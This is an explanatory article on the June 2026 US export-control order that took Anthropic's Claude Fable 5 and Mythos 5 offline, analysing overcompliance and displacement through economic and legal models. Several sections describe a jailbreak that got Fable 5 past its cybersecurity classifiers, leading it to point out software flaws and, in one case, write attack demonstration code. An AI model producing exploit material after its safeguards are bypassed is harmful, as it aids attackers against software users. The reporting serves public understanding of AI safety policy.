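# Overcompliance and displacement when governments restrict access to frontier AI models

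## What was ordered in June 2026, and what are overcompliance and displacement?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two AI models made by Anthropic, a leading AI developer based in San Francisco. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included, for most of the month. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that this was the first time the US government had used export controls, the rules on what may leave the country, to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

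Bank and foreign trade regulators have long known that an order like this can misfire in two ways. The firm may withdraw more than the law requires, which is called overcompliance. The people it turns away may then carry on elsewhere, perhaps somewhere worse, which is called displacement. Whether either happens with frontier models (the most capable AI models available at a given time) depends a good deal on what the government orders and how the models reach their users.

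### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Fable 5 went to the general public with a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When they flagged something related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that this affected under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went only to the security teams and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing, a programme that uses the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic has kept this arrangement. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Fable and Mythos are also one model,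 and only vetted organisations get Mythos.

Only the safeguards kept the public from using what Anthropic described as the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. That made any jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, more serious than usual. Anthropic had said at launch that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. It added that the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test, and that probably nobody could rule one out.

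Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. A couple of weeks before the June order, officials had also threatened export controls over an earlier Mythos model, because a foreign organisation with access to it had, the White House said, direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had cut off that customer, a telecoms firm, without any such threat. President Trump had also signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) noted that taking part was voluntary.

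On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also stressed that the cyber capabilities of every frontier model worried him, including other developers' models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

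Accounts of the earlier part of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1pm Eastern time giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that the caller did not explain. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21pm. It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply,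 according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. By about 10pm both models were unavailable worldwide.

Two weeks of almost daily meetings followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, dropping the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* carried his announcement. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, with an added classifier that blocked more requests than before. Mythos 5 came back more slowly, because when the controls ended only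 a set of US organisations had regained access and Anthropic was still discussing the other Glasswing partners with the government.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to point out security flaws in software, a task its classifiers should have blocked. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could use the flaw. Both sides roughly accept this account, but they disagree about what else the method could have made the model do and whether Anthropic refused to do anything about it.

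David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology and used to be his AI "czar", set out the government's case on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer product from the unrestricted capabilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amodei declined, and the government "reluctantly" issued the control. Sacks thought the refusal was inconsistent with Anthropic's earlier lobbying for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, since a bypass that lets a stranger operate a cyberweapon is serious. He denied that the restriction was linked to the Pentagon dispute and said he wanted it lifted as soon as Anthropic had fixed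 the bypass.

Another official went further, saying in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had not taken the request to fix the flaw seriously enough and had damaged the government's trust in it. According to officials, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Several sources added that the government had told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test case for the new executive order. Digital Today reported that the administration had the National Security Agency (NSA) review Amazon's findings before it acted, and judged the evidence sufficient. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a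 last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials may also have had another motive. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

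Anthropic disputed almost all of it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. It said this had turned up a handful of minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, no developer could release anything new. It did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in statute. A source close to the company disputed the alleged refusal, telling Fox Business that Anthropic never declined to fix anything and that the first call had contained no details, only the demand to pull the model within 90 minutes. A person close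 to the company also told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 before launch and had approved its release.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published at the end of the month, describes how the company reran the examples in the Amazon report on other models. Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter backing Anthropic.

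Anthropic's account of what the Amazon report contained is better supported than the officials'. Anthropic named the models it tested, and an outside specialist agreed with it after Anthropic showed her the report. The officials' evidence has become public mostly through descriptions to journalists. But rerunning the report's examples on weaker models shows only that those examples were ordinary. It doesn't show what a skilled attacker could have done by using the same bypass with Fable 5 on harder targets, which seems to be what frightened the officials. One of them told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the level of Mythos. Someone who thinks that would not be much reassured to learn that GPT-5.5 can find the same minor bugs. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed nothing peculiar to Mythos, but the published evidence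 is not enough to tell whether that is true.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, found Anthropic's first round of changes inadequate. Anthropic writes that researchers from the same center tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a weakness.

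### Why Anthropic could switch the models off at all

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer produces through training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are closed models, which means their weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or authorises, and the models run only there. Customers use them through Anthropic's own apps or connect their software through an API, an interface that sends requests to the server and returns the answers. Because all use passes through these servers, Anthropic could watch for misuse, add a classifier after launch, and cut off access worldwide within five hours of getting a letter.

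Once the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and modify them, including by training the safeguards away. A government letter cannot switch off the copies already on other people's machines. An order that cuts users off from a closed service may therefore displace some of them to software that nobody can monitor or recall.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item or technology abroad. Exporting without a required licence can lead to fines or prosecution. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a letter takes effect at once and skips the public consultation that a new regulation would need. The letter also applied inside the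 United States, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. "Foreign person" here means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's own staff. Lawyers dispute whether answering a question through an API is an export.

### Overcompliance, and two things that look like it

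Overcompliance occurs when a regulated party refuses or withdraws more than the law requires. It is measured against the law, not against what the official in charge wanted, and in this case the two may have differed. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Amodei realised that the letter in effect meant taking the models offline and called Lutnick back on the evening of 12 June, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. If so, Anthropic did what the government wanted, whether or not the letter's wording required it.

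Journalists described Anthropic's actions inconsistently, and their accounts implied different views of who was responsible. Albergotti wrote that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely. Herrera and Nolan wrote that it "interpreted" the directive as an effective ban. A few days earlier, Nolan had written that, by the company's own account, it had no option.

Sometimes a provider does more than an order requires when it could easily have done less. Anthropic left its other models running, but withdrawing Opus 4.8 as a precaution would have been a clear example, because the letter did not mention that model. This kind of excess comes from the provider's own judgement of its risks, and clearer wording or a promise of leniency might reduce it.

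A provider may also be willing to serve everyone the law allows but unable to identify them. Anthropic gave this explanation. The order took effect immediately and the company had no dependable way to check nationality in real time, so users in the United States lost Fable 5 along with users abroad. Reassurance from the government would not solve this problem, because the provider lacks a tool to identify permitted users, or the time to build one.

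Some people lose access because a company obeys an order that is itself too broad. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied his order to every foreign national. A Canadian accountant who lost access did so because the Commerce Department wrote the order that way. Calling this overcompliance blames the company for the department's drafting.

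### Displacement, and the hypothesis in two steps

Displacement occurs when users denied one service move to another instead of stopping the activity. The displacement rate is the share of blocked use that reappears on an alternative. If a shutdown blocks 1,000 requests a day and 600 of them move to other models, the rate is 60%. The rate doesn't measure harm. A user who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could wait, give up the task, switch to Opus 4.8, pay for a rival closed model, or download an open-weight one. The last three are displacement, but switching to Opus 4.8 kept the user with the same company. Opus 4.8 was less capable and was already handling the requests that Fable 5's classifiers rejected.

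Critics of the June order mostly did not separate overcompliance from displacement. Security specialists warned in Herrera and Nolan's article that government licensing of models would let rivals such as China "swoop in". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the order as a message to customers not to build their future on American AI. The critics' argument is a hypothesis with two steps. First, a blunt order leads providers to overcomply, so far more people lose access than the law requires. Losing access then pushes those people towards less safe models, which undoes some or all of the safety the order was meant to provide.

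Either step can occur without the other. A provider with good identity checks and steady lawyers might bar exactly the people named. Or it might shut down far too much, but if its users wait three weeks or move to something just as well guarded, the result is inconvenience and lost work rather than danger. Displacement can also occur without overcompliance. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Even if Anthropic had managed to block only foreigners, users like these would still have had to look for something else.

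## Why would a provider do more than an order requires?

A company that turns away lawful customers loses revenue, so overcompliance needs explaining. The usual explanation is that the company can't tell lawful customers from barred ones, faces heavy penalties if it serves a barred customer, and loses little by refusing a lawful one. Economists developed this explanation for polluters and banks, and most of it also applies to a company selling access to an AI model.

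### One doubtful customer

Take a customer who might, with some small probability, be a person the order bars. The provider can serve this customer without asking questions, check first, or refuse. Let R be what it earns from the customer, p the chance that serving them brings a penalty, F the size of the penalty and c the cost of a check. On average the provider makes:

- R − pF if it serves without checking
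- about R − c if it checks first (slightly less, because a few customers will fail)
- nothing if it refuses

The provider picks the option with the largest payoff. Serving without checking is more profitable than refusing when R is more than pF, and checking is more profitable than refusing when c is less than R. If neither condition holds, the provider refuses. Since nearly all of these customers are lawful, nearly all of the refusals are overcompliance.

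A natural figure for F is the maximum civil penalty under the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind US controls on exports of commercial technology. eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* lists the maximum as $374,474 per violation, which is still the 2025 amount. Agencies normally raise penalties for inflation each January, but OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that they did not in 2026 because a government shutdown left them without the October 2025 price data.

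Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being barred, and the government discovers every violation and imposes the maximum fine. The expected penalty is $37.45, nearly twice what the customer brings in. With a million customers, the provider would collect $20 million and expect to pay about $37 million in fines for the 100 who are barred. If a check costs $5, the provider checks everyone and keeps about $15 per customer. If a check costs $25, the provider refuses all one million, including 999,900 lawful customers.

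The provider has no reason to refuse a customer worth $2,000 a month with the same 1 in 10,000 chance, because serving that customer unchecked still leaves it about $1,963 ahead. It would pay for a $25 check, which costs less than the $37.45 of risk it removes, but it would skip the check if the only reliable one cost $50.

The gap widens for very large contracts. The maximum civil fine per violation is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is greater, a rule that Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* also describes. For a $1 million contract, that maximum is $2 million, so the contract is worth signing as long as the chance of a violation is below one half. The $20 customer is worth serving unchecked only if that chance is below about 1 in 18,700.

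The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) told Congress that these penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". A U.S. Senate bill, the *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, would raise the base maximum to $1.2 million and the alternative to four times the transaction's value. Commerce may well be right about smugglers, who know what they are shipping and weigh the fine against a large profit. But the same increase would raise the provider's expected penalty for serving the $20 customer to $120, and the provider doesn't know whether that customer is barred.

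These sums are rough. The expected penalty is lower because the government doesn't discover every violation or always impose the maximum fine. But the June letter also threatened criminal penalties, and a company in a dispute with the government has more than fines to worry about. If Commerce counted every request as a separate export, a subscriber who sent 1,500 requests in a month would expose the provider to a theoretical maximum fine of more than $560 million. Nobody would expect a fine that large over one subscription, but a company's lawyers would find it hard to predict the actual amount. Enforcement is also getting heavier. BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024.

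Checking also has a fixed cost. Suppose an identity system costs $2 million to build and $1 per customer to run, and the provider counts only one month's revenue. With 10,000 doubtful customers paying $20 a month each, checking costs $201 per customer, so the provider refuses them all. Checking becomes worthwhile above about 105,000 customers, and with a million it costs only $3 each. Large providers should therefore overcomply less than small ones, other things equal, and a company that already checks identities for another reason should overcomply even less. This assumes there is time to build the system. If building it takes two months and the order takes effect tonight, the provider can't check anyone tonight. Anthropic described its position in June in much the same way.

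Banks make the same calculation. *Debanked* (2024), from the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, attributes account closures in Britain to the cost of checking whether a customer is a criminal, which can be more than the customer's business is worth.

### When the provider is unsure of the law

The discussion so far assumes that the provider knows exactly what the law forbids and is unsure only about the customer. Often the provider is unsure about the law too, as in the dispute over whether an API answer counts as an export. Richard Craswell and John Calfee wrote the standard analysis of this problem. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) covers the legal side, and *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a Federal Trade Commission working paper, contains the mathematics. The model was published as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal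 Standards* (1986).

In the model, a firm chooses how far to take an activity that profits it and harms others. Their example is a railway whose trains throw sparks onto farmers' fields. Call the level of the activity x and the harm it does L(x). There is a legal limit, but the firm learns where it lies only after choosing x. If it has gone over, it pays for the whole harm. Let q(x) be the probability that the limit turns out to be below x, and x* the level that would be best for society, counting the firm's profits and everyone else's losses. At x*, the firm's gain from going slightly further is

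[1 − q(x*)] L′(x*) − q′(x*) L(x*)

where the dash means "how fast this changes as x rises". If the total is positive, the firm goes past x* and undercomplies. If it is negative, the firm stops short and overcomplies.

A firm that is unsure where the limit lies has two opposing incentives. The chance of escaping liability encourages it to go further, because somebody else would then bear the extra harm. But each step back makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay anything at all, which encourages caution. When the uncertainty is moderate and the possible limits are fairly close together, a small step back removes a lot of risk, so the firm does better by being cautious. When the limit could be almost anywhere, a step back barely changes the odds, so the firm may as well go ahead, particularly if enforcement is weak.

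A simple example shows both effects. A provider sorts its doubtful users into ten groups, from least to most doubtful, and earns $1 million from each group it serves. The law in fact allows it to serve five. The penalty for serving more than five is a flat $40 million, but if the government pursues only one violation in five, the expected penalty is $8 million. The table shows how many groups the provider should serve to earn the most.

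| What the provider knows about the limit | Government pursues one violation in five | Government pursues every violation |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly five groups | 5 | 5 |
| It is 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, all equally likely | 3 | 3 |
| It is anything from 0 to 10, all equally likely | 10 | 0 |

In the middle row, serving a fourth group would bring in $1 million but add a 1 in 5 chance of the penalty. Even with weak enforcement, that risk costs $1.6 million on average, so the provider stops at three groups and two lawful groups lose access. When the limit could be anything from 0 to 10, each extra group adds only a 1 in 11 chance of the penalty. With weak enforcement, that risk costs about $730,000 on average, which is less than the group brings in, so the provider serves all ten. If the government pursues every violation, the average cost of adding a group rises to more than $3.6 million, and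 the provider serves nobody.

Vague rules can lead companies to defy them or withdraw entirely, depending on how closely the government is watching. Enforcement might be relatively weak under a general regulation that covers thousands of exporters, but it is surely stronger when a cabinet secretary writes to one named company.

Calfee and Craswell show that a firm can overcomply even when a court is as likely to be too lenient as too strict, with the possible limits spread evenly around x*. It will do so if the harm it would have to pay for is large enough, and firms that dislike risk hold back further. The overcompliance comes from the sudden jump in what the firm owes once it crosses the line. If it paid only for the harm beyond the legal limit, a slight breach would cost almost nothing, and the model would predict only undercompliance. The fixed export penalty has such a jump, because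 a mistake over one $20 account can cost as much as a far more serious one.

The result also challenges the old advice on deterrence to divide the penalty by the chance of catching the offender. A government that catches one violation in ten would then charge ten times the harm. Calfee and Craswell find that this works when offenders pay only for the harm caused by exceeding the limit. When offenders who cross the limit must pay for all the harm, the right multiplier is always smaller than this rule implies, and it is below one where firms are already overcomplying.

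If all this is right, companies should value clear rules for their own sake. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, report that large, well-advised corporations lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity. US export policy has been moving away from clarity. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that government training and outreach for exporters have slowed while penalties have risen, and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a Commerce Department that engages less with industry.

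### How heavy fines can make reports worthless

Overcaution can also defeat a rule's purpose without any customer going elsewhere. The best-known model of this, in Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), concerns money laundering. Banks must report suspicious payments to the authorities. A bank is fined if it fails to report a payment that later turns out to be laundering, but not if it reports an innocent one.

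An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Of every 1,000 payments, 100 are laundering, and a bank that monitors them correctly classifies 90% of both the laundering and the legitimate payments. So 180 payments look suspicious, of which 90 are laundering, and 820 look clean, of which 10 are laundering. Monitoring costs $50 per payment and a report costs $100. The government investigates 5% of the payments that the bank doesn't report, and always determines correctly whether they are laundering.

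If the fine is below about $15,000, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all. Above that, it monitors and reports the 180, which is what the government wants. But a payment that looks clean still has a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and so about a 0.06% chance of costing the bank a fine. Once the fine passes $164,000, reporting those payments too is cheaper than risking the fine, so the bank reports all 1,000. A tenth of the reports are then about real laundering, the same share investigators would expect to find by picking payments at random.

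Prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first, then fall back to where they would be if banks reported nothing. At that point society is worse off than with no fines, because it has also paid for the monitoring and paperwork. Takáts concludes that fines on banks should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. A more worried government investigates more, which already makes it riskier for a bank to leave a payment unreported, and a higher fine on top may push the bank into reporting everything.

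Takáts found the US record consistent with this. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports filed by banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. US regulators complained of "defensive filing". The evidence isn't strong, since prosecutors' priorities may have changed over the same years, and Takáts calls the data scattered.

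*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) offers a better test, comparing Italian banks before and after inspections with banks that had none. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the inspectors then took action, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. More pressure therefore doesn't always make reporting less useful. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure can improve reporting until it passes a threshold. Nobody should assume that a given fine is past that threshold without checking.

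As in the banking model, too high a penalty can stop an AI provider from sorting suspicious customers from ordinary ones, though the provider is refusing customers rather than filing reports on them. The provider can see how people use its AI model and may have a fair idea which accounts look odd. That knowledge goes unused if the penalty is so high that the provider shuts out odd and ordinary accounts alike. Customers are also worse off than in the banking model, where a needless report costs the bank $100 and doesn't affect the customer.

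### Who pays for a wrongful refusal?

Takáts proposes charging banks a fee for each report, so that needless reports cost them money. A provider that refuses a lawful user pays no such fee. It loses only the revenue it would have earned from that user, who bears the rest of the loss.

Say a small design firm pays $20 a month for a model that is worth $200 a month to it. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that serving such a firm is a violation, and a violation does $500,000 of harm on average. The $200 benefit exceeds the expected harm of $50, so someone weighing everybody's interests would want the firm to have the model. But the provider earns only $20 and faces an expected penalty of $37.45, so it refuses unless it has a cheap way to check. Lawyers have long made the same argument about internet companies, which will delete many lawful posts by their users if they are liable for defamation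 and earn almost nothing from any one post.

Spier and Van Loo (2025) think people have relied on this argument too heavily. They deny that liability inevitably chills lawful activity, and point out that platforms make money from bad actors and can monitor automatically for harm. Without liability, a platform may be far too lax. The same is true of an AI company, which collects the subscription fee but bears little of the harm if a customer uses the model to break into a hospital's network.

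Their point about automatic monitoring applies to some AI orders much better than to others. Anthropic already runs classifiers on requests to its models, so an order to block a certain kind of request would mean adjusting those classifiers. No classifier can determine a user's nationality from a question about tax software, so an order that depends on the user's nationality makes c large and refusal likely.

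Competition gives a provider a reason not to overcomply, because some refused customers never come back. The calculation so far has counted only $20 lost per refused customer. Suppose the order lasts a month, one refused customer in ten leaves for good, and each would otherwise have stayed for two more years. Refusal then costs $20 plus a tenth of $480, or $68. That is more than the expected penalty of $37.45, so the provider should now serve the customer without a check. Overcompliance is therefore less attractive when users can easily switch, which means the two steps of the hypothesis work partly against each other. Critics of the June order tended to present them as reinforcing one another.

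### What should the evidence look like?

If the theory is right, providers will first cut off the customers who bring in little revenue and cost a lot to check. Free users would lose access before subscribers, and small subscribers before companies. A large company should keep its access even if it is more likely than these customers to cause a violation. If banks or AI providers mostly dropped their most dangerous customers and kept the rest, they would be screening competently, and this account of overcompliance would be wrong.

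Clearer rules should bring customers back if the provider excluded them because it was unsure what the law allowed. Telling the provider in the ten-group example that the limit is five restores access to two groups. Clearer rules should do little if a provider can't tell who its users are, as Anthropic says it can't. They can also reduce access, because a provider that was serving all ten groups in the hope of weak enforcement would cut back to five. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that lower uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant positions. So if firms become stricter after a regulator publishes guidance, the guidance hasn't necessarily failed, because the firms may have been breaking the rule before.

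Overcompliance should be rare when the order names particular people or products, the provider can check cheaply, and a small breach brings a small fine. It should also be rare when each customer is worth a lot. If a provider in that position still shuts out everyone, these factors don't explain why. Officials may have privately asked for more than the order contains, or the company may have already wanted to drop the business and used the order as a reason. *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (2024) lists regulatory pressure and business considerations alongside legal uncertainty as reasons why banks exceed their legal duties. These reasons can be hard to tell apart from outside, since in each case the customer gets a letter closing the account.

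## Was switching the models off for everyone overcompliance?

In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving most of its American customers after 12 June. Lutnick's letter required a licence but did not order the company to switch either model off. Anthropic said it withdrew them from everyone because it couldn't tell which customers it was still allowed to serve. That explanation holds only if the order covered ordinary use of the models and there was no workable way to check customers.

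### Who needed a licence?

The copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg required "an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models, "until further notice". Such a licence covers a particular transaction described in the exporter's application. Re-exporting means moving a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. Lutnick also included deemed exports.

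Read literally, these words covered everybody outside the United States, probably including an American on holiday in Paris, since Lutnick wrote of destinations as well as foreign persons. The only people clearly not covered were citizens and permanent residents inside the country.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, the regulation at 15 C.F.R. 744.22, applies where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported ability to attack computer systems gave Commerce a factual basis for finding such a risk, but it calls the order's worldwide scope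 unprecedented.

Companies can usually obey an "is informed" letter precisely. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters require licences for dealings with specific customers. A chip maker knows where its shipments go, so it can stop those sales and continue the rest. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic defined the barred group by a fact about each user that Anthropic had never needed to know, rather than by naming customers. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties for mistakes.

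### The case that ordinary use was not an export

If a Canadian lawyer working in Boston asks Fable 5 a question, the answer is a deemed export only if Anthropic has released controlled technology to her. She receives text but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model. It cites a 2016 rule in which BIS wrote that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology.

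The regulations on ordinary software also count against Commerce. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Giving a foreign national in the United States the source code for controlled software can be a deemed export, but giving them the object code is not. So the lawyer could receive a complete working copy of some controlled programs without a deemed export, and that is much more than she has as a user of Fable 5.

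When someone in Toronto uses a model, the question is whether anything controlled has left the United States. The model's weights stay on servers, which in Anthropic's case are typically in the United States. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

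Commerce had long taken a similar view of cloud services. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote access to software as outside the export rules as long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. The opinions cover cloud computing, deemed exports in the cloud and cloud-based storefronts. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* cites all three. Mayer Brown reports that companies have widely relied on the opinions and that they were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

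The House of Representatives has also acted as though BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Rozenshtein explains that the House thought this necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. The bill was still pending at the end of June. The vote is useful evidence of how people understood the law, but it is weaker than the advisory opinions because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt rather than to fill a definite gap.

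Phillips-Robins (2026), in *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, concluded that there was no "export" for the letter to restrict. On this view, the licence requirement applied to very little. Commerce could plausibly control the weights, but Rozenshtein notes that this would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, since the weights never reach customers. If so, Anthropic could have kept both models running for the public in every country.

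The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on an exception for software that has already been widely disseminated. This seems less promising, because Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the public but had never distributed the weights, and its best argument elsewhere is that users receive no part of the model.

### What Commerce could reply

The strongest reply is that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. If an American engineer emailed a foreign client instructions for building a controlled weapon component, the email could be an export, and using a cloud service to send it would make no difference. Export regulations define technology broadly, as information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item. Rozenshtein argues that some answers might fit this definition, for example if they helped someone build software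 for a cyberattack. Giving such an answer to a foreign user would plainly release the information to them. The advisory opinions would then be irrelevant, because they deal with access to software where no technology is transferred.

Lutnick's letter doesn't fit this theory well. He required a licence for the two models without mentioning particular answers and, as Mayer Brown points out, didn't identify the controlled items that the models would help someone develop or use. Most answers also fall well outside the definition. A Canadian who asks Fable 5 to tidy a lease, for example, gets no information about cyberweapons. If only dangerous answers are exports, a government could require a company to block those answers and leave the rest of the service alone.

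Commerce could respond that Anthropic had tried blocking them and the blocks had failed. Rozenshtein thinks the department would have to defend a complete ban on foreign access this way, as a precaution justified by inadequate safeguards. The legal argument therefore depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak. If the jailbreak unlocked Mythos's full abilities, any foreign user might obtain a controlled answer, and cutting off all of them looks less excessive. If it unlocked only what GPT-5.5 would provide anyway, the precaution is hard to justify for only one company's models.

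A second reply Commerce could make is that prolonged access gives away the technology by degrees, through distillation. A developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the original's abilities without the weights. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay answers that engineers can also work backwards from object code to source code, slowly and imperfectly, and the rules still leave object code out of deemed exports. Distillation is also a poor reason to cut off someone who asks 20 questions a week, because it takes so many queries that it can be addressed by limiting or investigating accounts that behave like a rival laboratory, whoever owns them.

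BIS has since claimed some power over remote access in an interim final rule. When it announced the rule, the bureau explained that people can now use advanced American computing power remotely, including through data centres outside the restricted countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The rule concerns computing power rather than AI models, but it suggests that the bureau no longer considers remote use beyond its reach, whatever Congress does with the pending bill.

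Under the rules as they stood in June, the argument that ordinary API use was not an export looks stronger than the argument that it was. But no court has tested it against this letter, and lawyers disagree about its strength. Phillips-Robins called the letter "legally deeply flawed", while Rozenshtein thought the framework was at least plausible on its face.

### Should Anthropic have relied on the narrow reading?

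Even for a company confident of winning, leaving the models on and waiting for Commerce to take it to court was unrealistic because the possible losses were so large. If Anthropic had kept serving a million foreign users, the maximum civil penalty would have been about $374 billion, counting one violation per user. Even if its lawyers put the chance of a court siding with Commerce at only one in ten, the expected penalty at that maximum would have been about $37 billion. No regulator would collect such a sum, but the directors of a company preparing to go public would not have wanted to find out how much Commerce would settle for.

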